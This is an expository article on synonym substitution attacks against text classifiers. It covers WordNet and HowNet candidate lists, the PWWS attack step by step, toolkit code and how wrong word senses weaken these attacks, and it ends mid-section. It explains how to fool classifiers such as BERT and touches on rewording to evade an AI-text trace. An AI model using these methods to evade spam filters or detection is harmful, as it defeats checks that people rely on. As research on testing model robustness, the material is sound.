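# Synonym substitution attacks on text classifiers with WordNet, HowNet and domain word lists, and the problem of word sense

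## Text classifiers, synonym attacks and word senses

A synonym substitution attack changes the output of a text classifier by replacing words in a text with supposed synonyms. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test classifiers. If a review or an email keeps its meaning but gets a new label, the classifier seems to depend too much on particular words. Many attacks take their replacements from an existing word list. WordNet, a database of English words, and HowNet, a database of Chinese and English words, cover general vocabulary, while DrugBank supplies alternative names for medicines. Much of the doubt about these attacks arises because general word lists connect words in particular meanings, while an attack usually looks up only the spelling.

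### What a text classifier computes

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or world news or sport. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Many also give a probability for every class, and an attacker who can see those probabilities can tell how close a text is to getting a different label.

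Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use a small classifier for film reviews as an example in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. The classifier represents each review as six numbers, including counts of words from a positive list and a negative list. It multiplies each number by a learned weight (2.5 for the positive count, −5.0 for the negative count), then adds the results and a constant to get a score *z*. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts this score into the probability that the review is positive. Their sample review has three positive words and two negative ones, and its score of 0.833 gives a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative". With more than two classes, the softmax function replaces the sigmoid. It raises *e* to the power of each class's score and divides by the sum of these values over all classes, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

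The same arithmetic shows how a synonym can flip a label. Suppose someone replaces "enjoyable", one of the positive words in the sample review, with "pleasurable", which isn't on the classifier's list. The positive count falls from three to two, *z* drops by 2.5 to −1.667, and the probability of "positive" falls to about 0.16. The label is now "negative", though readers would see the same opinion in both versions. Neural classifiers learn their own features instead of counting words from a list, which makes it much harder to explain why a given swap changes the output, but an attacker needs only the probabilities.

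### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The idea came to text from image classification, where an attacker can change pixels so slightly that nobody sees the difference. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different sequences of words are never entirely indistinguishable. Researchers therefore usually require an altered text to keep the original's meaning, rather than look identical to it.

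*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software library for running such attacks, gives an example in which a sentiment classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% probability. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" makes the label negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%. The practical worry is that a spammer could reword a message until it passes the filter and still make the same pitch.

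Exact definitions differ on a point that turns out to matter. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, start from a text *x* that the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is then a text *x\** that differs from *x* by a small change and has a different most probable class. Their formula leaves out the true label of *x\**; it relies on the smallness of the change to keep that label where it was. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, write the true label in. They imagine an oracle *c* that always gives the correct label, and require, for a classifier *f* and an altered text *x′* close to *x*:

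f(x′) ≠ c(x′) = c(x) = f(x)

This definition requires the classifier to be right about the original text and wrong about the altered text, while the correct label stays the same. It is the better definition, but nobody has the oracle it depends on. An attack program that runs through thousands of texts needs a quick substitute for the oracle, so it uses the synonym list.

### How an attack runs

Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, drew each word's possible replacements from synonyms ("nice" or "decent" for "good"), typos that happen to be real words ("god"), and keywords typical of a film genre. They also cited textfool, public code that already swapped words for synonyms and typos.

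Later attacks on a classifier, the victim model, mostly have four parts.

For each word in the text, the attack collects a set of possible replacements. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) uses *Sᵢ* for the set of candidates for word *wᵢ*. At each position, the attacker either keeps *wᵢ* or replaces it with a member of *Sᵢ*.

An attack needs fewer swaps if it starts with the words that most affect the classifier's output. Ren and colleagues measure a word's saliency by replacing it with a marker for an unknown word and recording how far the probability of the correct class falls. For their basic measure, Samanta and Mehta delete the word instead. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) chooses which words to replace using LIME, a tool that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. It still takes its synonyms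 from WordNet.

Trying every combination of synonym swaps is impractical. A text with twenty replaceable words and five candidates for each has 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 quadrillion, since each word can also stay as it is. A greedy search goes through the words in order, keeps the most damaging swap at each position, and stops when the label changes. For the same text, that takes at most a hundred trials, plus those needed to order the words. A greedy search can miss a combination that would have worked, so a failed attack does not prove that a classifier is safe.

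A constraint is a check that a swap or an altered text must pass before the attack can use it, such as a grammar check or a minimum similarity score. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as the set of altered texts that the permitted swaps can produce and that satisfy the constraints.

Morris and colleagues divide the process a little differently in their library, TextAttack. They call building candidates the transformation, combine ordering and searching into the search method, and treat the test for success (the goal function) as a separate part. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, follows the same scheme. Some attacks in the library check little. In the code for Ren and colleagues' WordNet attack, the only constraints bar changing the same word twice and changing very common words such as "the". No constraint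 tests whether the sentence keeps its meaning, so that depends entirely on the word list.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a version the victim model gets wrong. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack succeeds on 450 of those 900, its success rate is 50%. The classifier's accuracy after the attack is 45%, because it still labels 450 of the 1,000 texts correctly. Papers report either number, and the two figures are easy to mix up.

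The word replacement rate is the number of replaced words divided by the number of words in the original texts, so three swaps in a sixty-word review give a rate of 5%. A low rate is only weak evidence that an attack preserves meaning, though Ren and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. Replacing "good" with "bad" in that review gives a rate of under 2% but may reverse the verdict. Neither measure depends on whether the new word was a suitable synonym, so an attack can score well on both with bad replacements.

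### Words, senses and synonyms

"Word" can mean several things, and an attack has to distinguish them. A word form is the string that appears in the text, such as "mice" or "sung". The lemma is the form under which a dictionary lists the word. In *Embeddings*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the examples of "mouse" for "mice" and "sing" for "sang" and "sung". To replace "mice" with a synonym, a program must look up "mouse" and then make the replacement plural. The part of speech is the word's grammatical class. "Bright" is an adjective in "a bright lamp" and an adverb in "the stars shone bright".

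A word sense is one of a word's meanings, as listed in a dictionary or database. Polysemy means having more than one sense. Some linguists reserve the term for related senses and use "homonymy" for unrelated ones, such as the "bank" that holds money and the "bank" of a river. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) use "polysemy" for both in *Word Senses and WordNet*. The wider usage suits this subject because an attack can go wrong whether or not a word's senses are related.

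"Bright" can mean clever, and it can mean giving or full of light. Merriam-Webster's thesaurus entry *bright* lists "smart", "intelligent" and "brainy" as alternatives in "bright students", and "sunny", "clear" and "dazzling" in "a bright day". Swapping words between the two groups changes or loses the meaning: "sunny students" are cheerful, not clever, and "a brainy day" makes little sense. "Bright" and "smart" are therefore synonyms only in one sense of each word. "Brilliant" appears in both groups because it also has both senses.

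Jurafsky and Martin make the same point with "big" and "large". The words are interchangeable for the size of a plane, but a "big sister" is not a "large sister", because "big" has a sense of "older" that "large" lacks. They also describe testing whether two uses of a word belong to different senses by joining them in one sentence and seeing whether it sounds odd. "The lamp and the student are both bright" sounds like a joke, which suggests two senses. The test does not settle every case, and dictionaries tend to split senses more finely than most computer programs need.

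An attack that looks up "bright" by spelling alone puts synonyms of different senses, such as "smart" and "sunny", in one candidate set. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) call a substitution matched-sense if it uses a synonym of the sense the word has in the sentence, as when "smart students" replaces "bright students". A mismatched-sense substitution uses a synonym of another sense, as with "sunny students". Their own example is a film review that includes "I highly recommend it". "Commend" fits the sense of expressing a good opinion. "I highly urge it" doesn't work, because "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" only in the sense of pushing for something.

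### The argument behind the attacks

When researchers treat a successful attack as evidence of a flaw in the classifier, they rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The list gives synonyms of the word that the attack replaces.
2. Replacing a word with a synonym keeps the meaning of the sentence.
3. A text that keeps its meaning keeps its true label.
4. So if the victim model labelled the original correctly and labels the altered text differently, the new label is the model's error.

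The reasoning is valid: given 1 to 3, statement 4 follows. The sections below test each premise.

Premises 1 and 2 are both plausible, but it is hard to find a meaning of "synonym" that makes them true together. On the strict definition that Jurafsky and Martin give in *Embeddings*, two words are synonyms if one can replace the other in any sentence without changing the conditions under which the sentence is true. Premise 2 is then close to true by definition, but a list of synonyms would be nearly empty. Real lists use a looser standard. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes each WordNet synonym set as representing one underlying concept, and WordNet's documentation requires only that the words in a set be "interchangeable in some context". Premise 1 is easy to satisfy on that standard, but premise 2 no longer follows, because the words may not be interchangeable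 in the text being attacked. An attack may also make a dozen swaps in one text, and slight shifts of meaning can add up to a large one.

Premise 3 is safer, but it has exceptions. Morris and colleagues accept it as a general rule in their paper on reevaluating adversarial examples, but they give the counterexample of a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Sentiment analysis has a more ordinary version of the problem. "Innocent" and "naive" are close in meaning, but "innocent" is more positive, and a sentiment label depends partly on how positive the words are.

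A classifier can still be wrong when a substitution changes the meaning of a phrase. If an attack puts "sunny students" into a news story about schools, the story is still about schools, and a classifier that moves it to the sports pages has made a mistake. Whether the new label is wrong can depend on the rest of the text. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, their attack changed "funny" to "laughable" in an enthusiastic film review, and the classifier switched from positive to negative. The review later calls the film "highly recommended", so "negative" is still the wrong label. If the whole review had been "This movie was funny", the same swap would have made it negative, and the classifier would have been right to change its answer.

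## WordNet synonym sets as a source of replacement words

"Laughable" got into that review because WordNet groups it with "funny". Psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985 so that people could search a dictionary by concept and not just alphabetically. An attack, however, needs words that fit a particular sentence. WordNet contains much of the information needed to find them, but the usual way of looking words up ignores most of it.

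### Synsets, glosses and sense order

WordNet represents each word sense by a synset, the set of one or more synonyms that have that sense (Miller, 1995). A word with three senses therefore belongs to three synsets. Each synset also has a gloss (a short definition, often with an example sentence) and links to other synsets, such as those with broader or narrower meanings.

"Recommend", the word in Chiang and Lee's example, has a conveniently small entry. HyperDic, a website that displays WordNet's contents, lists three senses, all of them verbs:

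| Members of the synset | Gloss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| recommend, urge, advocate | push for something | "The travel agent recommended strongly that we not travel on Thanksgiving Day" |
| recommend, commend | express a good opinion of | "Sam and Sue recommend the movie" |
| recommend | make attractive or acceptable | "Honesty recommends any person" |

Open English Wordnet (2024), a newer open version of the database, still has the first two synsets with the same members and glosses.

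WordNet lists the senses of a word in a fixed order, based on how often each sense occurs in texts that people have tagged with senses, according to its manual page *wnlicens(7)*. Sense 1 is normally the most common, at least in those texts.

WordNet 3.0 has 117,659 synsets, according to Princeton's statistics page, *wnstats* (2006). They contain 155,287 words and phrases, which form 206,941 word-sense pairs. The word count includes a string once for each part of speech it can have; counting each string only once gives 147,278. Another copy of *wnstats* gives 117,597 synsets and 155,327 words and phrases, so the figures in papers vary a little.

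| Part of speech | Words and phrases | Share with several senses | Average number of senses for those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 117,798 | 14% | 2.79 |
| Verbs | 11,529 | 46% | 3.57 |
| Adjectives | 21,479 | 23% | 2.71 |
| Adverbs | 4,481 | 16% | 2.50 |

Only 17% of WordNet entries have more than one sense. This figure understates the problem of word sense because WordNet contains many rare nouns and technical phrases with a single meaning, while common words in reviews and news stories tend to have several.

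A single sense provides few synonyms. By the same totals, a synset has 1.76 members on average. Each of the 117,659 synsets needs one of the 206,941 pairs for its first member, which leaves 89,282 pairs. These can give a second member to at most 89,282 synsets, so at least 28,377 synsets contain only one word or phrase and offer no synonym. The third sense of "recommend" is one of these. An attack that kept to the right sense would often have few or no replacements to try.

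### What a bare-word lookup returns

Most programs reach WordNet through NLTK, the Natural Language Toolkit for Python. NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet* shows that looking up "dog" returns eight synsets, seven for nouns and one for a verb. NLTK labels each synset with one of its members, here "dog" (twice), "frump", "cad", "frank", "pawl", "andiron" and "chase". A frank is a sausage, a pawl is a catch that stops a wheel from turning backwards, and an andiron holds logs in a fireplace. The other words are all good synonyms for "dog" in some sense, but an attack that pools them can turn "the dog barked" into "the andiron barked".

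Let σ₁, σ₂, …, σₖ be the synsets that contain a word *w*, one for each of its *k* senses. The candidate set from a bare-word lookup is their union, without *w* itself:

C(w) = (σ₁ ∪ σ₂ ∪ … ∪ σₖ) \ {w}

If *w* has sense *j* in the sentence under attack, the matched-sense candidates are σⱼ \ {w}, and everything else in C(w) is a mismatched-sense candidate. C(w) depends on neither *j* nor the sentence, so the candidates for "dog" are the same in a story about a kennel as in one about a sausage stall.

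For "recommend", the union is {urge, advocate, commend}, of which only "commend" suits a film review.

"Dog" is a worse case. The other members of its animal synset are "domestic dog" and "Canis familiaris". An attack that replaces one word with one word has to discard both, which leaves only candidates from other senses.

NLTK's lookup can also filter by part of speech. Asking for "dog" as a noun removes "chase" but keeps "cad" and "andiron". Asking for "recommend" as a verb removes nothing, since all three of its senses are verbs.

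### Probability weighted word saliency

Ren and colleagues published the probability weighted word saliency (PWWS) attack in 2019. They chose WordNet partly because of faults in earlier attacks. One by Yang and others cut a classifier's accuracy below 5% by replacing five words per text, but it did not restrict the meaning of the new words and sometimes inserted antonyms. Another altered letters, producing misspellings such as "plcae" and "herat" that a spell checker can correct. A WordNet synonym is at least spelled correctly and has some connection to the original word.

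PWWS starts with a text *x* = w₁w₂…wₙ that the classifier labels correctly as *y*, and it needs only the classifier's probabilities.

1. **Collect candidates.** For each word wᵢ, the attack builds a set Lᵢ that contains all the word's WordNet synonyms. For names and numbers it adds one further candidate, by a rule described below.

2. **Choose a substitute.** The attack tries each candidate on its own in the original text and keeps the one that most reduces the probability of the correct label:

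   wᵢ* = argmax over w′ in Lᵢ of [P(y | x) − P(y | x with w′ in place of wᵢ)]

   The reduction that this best candidate achieves is ΔPᵢ*.

3. **Measure saliency.** This is the unknown-word measure described in the previous section:

   S(wᵢ) = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ unknown)

4. **Score each position.** The attack turns the saliencies into weights with a softmax and multiplies each weight by the reduction from step 2:

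   Hᵢ = [e^S(wᵢ) / (e^S(w₁) + … + e^S(wₙ))] × ΔPᵢ*

5. **Replace in order of score.** Starting from the highest Hᵢ, the attack puts in the chosen substitutes one after another, keeping the earlier ones, and stops as soon as the label changes. If it runs out of words first, it has failed on that text.

Only step 1 takes meaning into account. After that, candidates are chosen by the classifier's probabilities, regardless of whether they have the right sense. Including extra senses can never weaken the substitute selected in step 2, because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the maximum over any subset. An attacker who cares only about the success rate therefore has no reason to remove candidates with the wrong sense.

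Unless saliencies are very large, the order mostly follows the reductions from step 2. The softmax divides by the same sum for every word, so the order depends only on e^S(wᵢ) × ΔPᵢ*. A word with a saliency of 0.30 gets only 1.35 times the weight of a word with a saliency of zero.

PWWS also chooses each substitute by testing it in the original text, and does not revise the choice after earlier swaps. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, object that greedy attacks of this kind change each position at most once and so explore a small part of the possible texts. Their method searches more widely, but it takes its candidates from existing attacks, including WordNet lists. A better search over the same candidates will find more texts that fool the classifier, but the replacements will be no better as synonyms.

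The attack takes the extra candidate for a name or a number from the training data. According to the paper's main text, the candidate for a text with label *y* is the most frequent entity of the same type (a place for a place, a number for a number) that doesn't occur in texts labelled *y*. The appendix describes a looser rule, in which the replacement for any number in a negative film review is 7, the most common number in positive reviews. The program must have followed something closer to the looser rule, since some negative reviews surely contain a 7.

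These swaps are not synonym substitutions, and their effect on a text varies. One reviewer wrote that it took "three" attempts to get through a film. PWWS changed this to "7", and the classifier switched from negative to positive with 79.15% confidence. Needing seven attempts is, if anything, harsher criticism, so the classifier was wrong. In another review, PWWS put a 7 into the rating "1/10". The rest of that review is still scathing, but a score is direct evidence about the label, so changing it is a poor test of whether a classifier can handle rewording.

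### A worked example

Take the film review "I highly recommend it" and a classifier that gives "positive" a probability of 0.90. All the probabilities in this example are invented; the synsets are WordNet's. Trying the three candidates for "recommend" gives these results:

| Candidate | Sense it shares with "recommend" | Reduction | P(positive) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| urge | push for something | 0.45 | 0.45 |
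| advocate | push for something | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| commend | express a good opinion of | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Step 2 selects "urge". Suppose the saliencies are 0.30 for "recommend", 0.10 for "highly" and zero for "I" and "it". The softmax weight of "recommend" is e^0.30 / (e^0.30 + e^0.10 + e^0 + e^0) = 1.350 / 4.455 = 0.303. "Highly" has a weight of 0.248, and the other two words have 0.224 each. The score for "recommend" is 0.303 × 0.45 = 0.136.

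The attack replaces "highly" first only if one of its synonyms reduces the probability of "positive" by more than 0.55. Otherwise, it first replaces "recommend" with "urge", which lowers the probability to 0.45 and changes the label to "negative". The attack then stops after one swap, with "I highly urge it".

Open English Wordnet, like the original database, lists only "commend" as a synonym of "recommend" in the sense "express a good opinion of". If the attack had used only that synset, the probability would have been 0.85 and the label would not have changed. Using only the first listed sense would have excluded "commend", the right candidate, because HyperDic lists "push for something" first.

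"I highly urge it" no longer expresses an opinion of the film, and most readers would find it odd, even though recommending a film arguably involves pushing people to see it and WordNet's senses do overlap. "I highly commend it" keeps the right sense but is a little stiff, so picking the right synset doesn't guarantee a natural sentence.

### The 2019 results

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB film reviews (positive or negative), AG's News (four news topics) and Yahoo! Answers (ten topics). The classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), which pick up short patterns of words or characters, and LSTMs, which process a text in sequence. Both were common choices in 2019 but are now long out of date, so the results are of historical interest and are limited evidence about current models.

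| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy after PWWS | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | word-based CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 3.81% |
| IMDB | two-directional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| AG's News | character-based CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 18.93% |
| AG's News | word-based CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers | word-based CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 25.43% |

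PWWS became known for its IMDB results, which correspond to a success rate of about 94% against the word-based CNN. The reviews average 326 words, so the attack changed about a dozen words in each. On the news and Yahoo texts, the success rate is closer to 40%, and PWWS had to replace between a sixth and a third of all the words. A text with a third of its words automatically replaced is hard to describe as slightly altered.

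Four simpler attacks with the same WordNet candidates help separate the effect of the list from the effect of the method. Replacing words with random synonyms until the label changed lowered the word-based CNN's accuracy on IMDB to 45.36%, with 22.01% of the words replaced. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word, but taking the words in reading order, lowered it to 10.00% with 15.06% replaced. Careful choice of synonyms therefore accounts for most of the drop in accuracy, and the PWWS ordering mainly reduces the number of replacements.

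Altered texts made against one CNN also lowered the accuracy of three other classifiers on IMDB. When Ren and colleagues added up to 4,000 altered reviews to the training data, the retrained CNN did better on both clean and attacked reviews. Neither result depends on the replacements being true synonyms. For example, a classifier can learn from an odd sentence if its label is correct.

The researchers hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge three groups of texts, each with 100 originals and their altered versions. The workers labelled every text and scored from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

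| Group | Classifier's accuracy, original and altered | Workers' accuracy, original and altered | Suspicion score, original and altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-based CNN | 99.0%, 22.0% | 98.0%, 93.0% | 1.80, 2.50 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 86.0%, 12.0% | 93.0%, 88.0% | 1.70, 2.08 |
| AG's News, character-based CNN | 81.0%, 69.0% | 63.9%, 58.0% | 2.62, 2.89 |

On IMDB the workers' accuracy fell by five percentage points, while the classifiers' fell by more than seventy. This is decent evidence that most altered reviews kept their true label, which is premise 3 of the argument in the previous section. It is much weaker evidence for premise 2, that the meaning stayed the same, because a reader can easily label a long review correctly despite a dozen strange words. Ren and colleagues did not ask the workers to compare the two versions of a text or to say whether a new word fitted its sentence.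 They used the suspicion score as their measure of similarity. The scores rose in all three groups, which they took as a sign that some synonyms were less accurate than the original words.

The news group provides very little evidence, because the workers agreed with the official labels on only 63.9% of the unaltered stories. The classifier's accuracy was higher than that even under attack.

### Whose swaps were they?

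The appendix to the PWWS paper shows one negative film review as altered by PWWS and by each of four simpler attacks. PWWS changed only the "1/10" rating. The startling replacements come from the simpler attacks, and readers can easily blame the wrong method for them. The attack that replaces words in order of saliency alone changed "nose" to "nozzle". That attack, the random attack and the attack that uses the classifier's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each word, all changed "story" to "taradiddle", an old word for a fib. All four simpler attacks changed "sleep" to "quietus", which means death.

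Ren and colleagues present this as a point in favour of PWWS, and it does show that PWWS makes fewer changes. But all five methods used the same synonym lists, so PWWS could also have replaced "nose" with "nozzle"; the attack worked here without that change.

In other examples, some PWWS swaps keep the sense, such as "nuclear" to "atomic", "hilarious" to "uproarious" and "strange" to "unusual", but others change it. In a story about the biotech sector, PWWS replaced the "volatility" of the market with "excitability". It changed a police "chief" to a "headman". In a toy truck seller's request for a "good" offer, it used "unspoilt", which is a synonym for "good" when the word describes meat that hasn't gone bad. It also changed a "great" show to a "big" one, although WordNet groups those two words in a synset meaning "heavily pregnant". That swap was enough to turn a positive label negative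 with 87.76% confidence.

Replacing "funny" with "laughable" fails for a different reason. WordNet puts both words in one synset for things that provoke laughter, so the swap preserves the sense listed there. But "laughable" also has a scornful sense, which readers are likely to think of first. A lookup that found the right sense of "funny" would still have allowed the substitution.

In some of the printed successes, the classifier was also barely confident in the original label. It gave the truck seller's text its original label with 10.04% confidence and its new label with 10.01%. With ten classes, an even split would give each 10%, so almost any change might have changed the label. The "funny" review is more impressive, since the classifier went from 96.72% confident in "positive" to 74.78% confident in "negative" after one swap.

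### WordNet lookup in three toolkits

Many researchers now run WordNet attacks through a ready-made library, so a few lines of code settle which candidates a large number of experiments use. Three libraries filter the union of senses in different ways:

| Library | Part of speech | Phrases | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack | ignores it | drops them | none in the lookup |
| OpenAttack | must match | keeps the first word | skips "be", "am", "is" and "are" |
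| TextFlint | must match | drops them | at most five candidates |

TextAttack's *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet* has the simplest code. It goes through every synset that NLTK returns for a word and collects all single-word members that differ from the original, so verb senses can supply candidates for a noun. The library's version of PWWS uses this lookup but omits the rule for names and numbers because, according to a note in TextAttack, that rule needs the full dataset and its true labels in advance. PWWS results from TextAttack therefore come from a slightly different attack than the one Ren and colleagues tested.

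Looking up synonyms in WordNet can produce nonsensical replacements for very common words. WordNet contains no pronouns, but a search for "I" returns synsets for iodine and the number one. TextAttack's PWWS avoids such replacements only because a separate constraint prevents it from changing common words.

OpenAttack retrieves WordNet synsets of the right part of speech, which is an improvement, though its handling of phrases is faulty. The code is meant to reject long phrases, but an earlier line cuts every synonym to its first word, so no long phrases remain to be rejected. "Domestic dog" becomes "domestic", and the library would change "the dog barked" to "the domestic barked". The same truncation probably explains two odd substitutions in the PWWS appendix, where simpler attacks changed "movie" to "motion" and "sense" to "mother". WordNet lists "motion picture" as a synonym of "movie"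 and "mother wit" as a synonym of "sense". If truncation is the cause, the researchers' own program cut phrases to their first word too.

TextFlint, which alters texts to test how well language programs handle the changes, keeps all of a word's synsets that have the right part of speech, although names in its code suggest that it chooses one sense. A comment in the synonym code refers to a "get_wsd function", and WSD usually stands for word sense disambiguation, which means automatically deciding which listed sense a word has in a text. The function itself is named "lesk", after a disambiguation method from 1986, but it compares nothing with the surrounding words. The library then keeps five of the candidates in whatever order Python stores them, so the frequency order of WordNet's senses is also lost.

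For the verb "recommend", all three libraries return the same replacements, "urge", "advocate" and "commend". A part-of-speech filter rejects the verb "chase" as a replacement for the noun "dog", but it can't separate two senses of the same verb. This matters because verbs have more senses per word in WordNet than any other part of speech.

### Plain lookup in recent papers

Researchers have known about wrong-sense swaps for years (a later section gives Chiang and Lee's count of them), but plain WordNet lookup is still in use. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, from 2025, takes what it calls the "closest synonyms" from WordNet through NLTK. The paper describes no step for choosing a sense. One of its example synonym swaps replaces "Average" with "average", which changes only the capitalization.

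For comparison, its authors ran TextAttack's PWWS against a film-review classifier. The attack changed twists that "make the formula feel fresh" to twists that "crap the formula feel fresh", because WordNet lists "make" and "crap" as synonyms in the sense of "defecate". It also changed a director's "tremendous skill" to "terrible skill". Those two words share a synset because "terrible" can mean "extreme", as in "a terrible hurry", but here the swap turns praise into an insult, which WordNet was supposed to prevent.

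The paper's own attack made twelve versions of the text "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability.", each with one word replaced by a synonym. The paper reports that 91% of them fooled BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, while none fooled DistilBERT, a smaller relative. The replacements for "poor" included "hapless", from a sense about deserving pity, and "inadequate" and "short", which share a synset meaning not sufficient to meet a need. That second sense fits the text, though "short stability" isn't natural English. All three made BERT label the text positive, "inadequate" with 80.1% confidence. So a synonym didn't need to have the wrong sense to fool this classifier, but one artificial text is weak evidence for any broader claim.

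Chang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis*, use WordNet to test whether a statistical trace in AI-written text survives rewording. Their system leaves this trace to show whether the AI edited a person's draft or wrote the text from a short idea. In the test, they replaced a random share of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with words from WordNet synsets. Even with every replaceable word changed, accuracy fell by less than about 0.06 on text from GPT-2 and 0.14 on text from LLaMA-3.

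They justify the test by saying that synonym substitution "largely preserves the original semantics", and they describe checking part of speech but not word sense. Using synonyms with the wrong sense may be harmless for their purpose, since a trace that survives bad synonyms should also survive good ones. But it makes the test a poor imitation of someone trying to disguise AI-written text, who would need the result to make sense.

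## HowNet and words that share the same meaning labels

WordNet often has no synonym for the sense a word has in a sentence, so an attack that relies on it can have no substitute to try. HowNet gives an attacker several times as many candidates. It describes every sense of a word with labels for basic parts of meaning, rather than grouping synonyms as WordNet does. An attack can treat two words as interchangeable when their labels match. Whether the new word fits depends on how detailed the labels are and whether they belong to the right sense.

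### Sememes and annotations

A sememe is a unit of meaning that cannot be divided further. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *OpenHowNet*, give the examples of "man", which combines "human", "male" and "adult", and "boy", which combines "human", "male" and "child". Some linguists believe that a limited set of sememes could make up the meanings of all words. Zhendong Dong and his son Qiang Dong set out to build such a set in the 1990s by extracting, merging and filtering the meanings of thousands of Chinese characters. They published HowNet in 1999. By January 2019 it had 2,187 sememes and 229,767 annotated senses, covering 127,266 Chinese words and 104,025 English ones. OpenHowNet is a free version of the data, with software for searching it.

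Every sense has its own annotation of at most eight sememes, according to *Sememe Prediction* (2018). The sememes form a small tree. *Incorporating Chinese Characters of Words for Lexical Sememe Prediction* (2018) gives the example of the Chinese word for "ironsmith", whose main sememe, "human", is modified by "occupation", "metal" and "industrial".

The word "apple" has four different annotations in the documentation for the software, THUNLP's *OpenHowNet-API*:

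| Sense of "apple" | Sememes |
|---|---|
| fruit | fruit |
| tree | tree, reproduce, fruit |
| computer | computer, PatternValue, able, bring, SpecificBrand |
| phone | tool, communicate, PatternValue, able, bring, SpecificBrand |

HowNet's annotation for the computer sense of "apple" means roughly "a portable computer of a specific brand". The fruit sense has only one sememe, which doesn't distinguish apples from other fruit.

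### The matching rule

Zang, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, used these annotations to find replacement words. Under their rule, a word *w* may become *w\** if some sense of *w* has the same sememes as some sense of *w\**, and the two words have the same part of speech. If A(s) stands for the sememes of a sense *s*, the candidate set is:

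H(w) = {w\* ≠ w : A(s) = A(s\*) for some sense s of w and some sense s\* of w\*, and w\* has the same part of speech as w}

An earlier version of the paper, *Open the Boxes of Words* (Zang, Yang and colleagues, 2019), had a looser rule. Two sememes also counted as identical if one was a broader term for the other.

The senses in HowNet can be sorted into groups with identical labels. The candidates for *w* are the words of the right part of speech in any group that contains a sense of *w*. A bare-word lookup in WordNet works the same way, with synsets as the groups, so HowNet has the same problem with word sense. In "she peeled the apple", the rule allows words that match the fruit, but also words that match the tree, the computer or the phone. All of these are nouns, so checking the part of speech doesn't exclude the wrong senses.

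The rule also accepts any sense of the new word, so a candidate may match through a rare sense that no reader would think of, even if the attack happens to have used the right sense of the original.

The code for attacking Chinese text in OpenAttack follows the rule closely. It compares every sense of one word with every sense of the other, and a single match is enough. Its part-of-speech check accepts a candidate if any of its senses has the right part of speech, even when the matching sense has a different one. The code also compares sets of sememes without considering the relations between them. In an invented example, "a human who employs someone" and "a human whom someone employs" would both become {human, employ}, and the attack could replace "boss" with "employee".

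OpenAttack ranks candidates with more matching pairs of senses first, which matters if the user limits how many the attack may try. Repeated entries distort this ranking. OpenHowNet has six entries for the Chinese word for "apple", three for the tree and one each for the fruit, the computer and the phone. A word with one entry for a tree of this kind therefore gets three matches and ranks above a word with one entry for a fruit, which gets only one, even when the text is a recipe.

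### Equal labels without equal meanings

Even if an attack knew the right sense of a word, it would still depend on the assumption, stated in *Chinese Word Sense Embedding with SememeWSD and Synonym Set* (2022), that two senses with the same sememes "are supposed to have the same meaning".

The OpenHowNet documentation gives good reason to doubt that words with the same sememes are synonyms. In its example of scoring word similarity by sememes, the Chinese words for "apple" and "pear" get 1.0. The computer sense of "apple" also scores 1.0 with its nearest words, IBM, Dell, Toshiba, Lenovo and Sony, but only 0.865 with "iPad". The same companies appear in the documentation's example of how to look up a word's synonyms.

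These scores are reasonable if the aim is to find things of the same kind. An apple and a pear are both fruit, and a set of about 2,000 labels can't have a separate one for every fruit, dish and company. But sharing a category doesn't make two words synonyms. WordNet handles this better because it gives different fruits their own synsets and links them to a broader one.

Matching words by sememe can also find true synonyms. One altered film review in Zang and colleagues' paper replaces "lack" with "dearth" in the phrase "utter lack of tension". Sememes work worst for concrete nouns whose annotation gives little more than a category.

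### The "pie" example

Zang and colleagues illustrate HowNet's advantage with a film review sentence that begins "She breaks the pie dish". They found no synonym for "pie" in WordNet, but HowNet gave them 63 candidates, including "cheese", "popcorn", "ham", "cream", "cake", "pizza" and "chocolate". They describe many of the 63 as appropriate.

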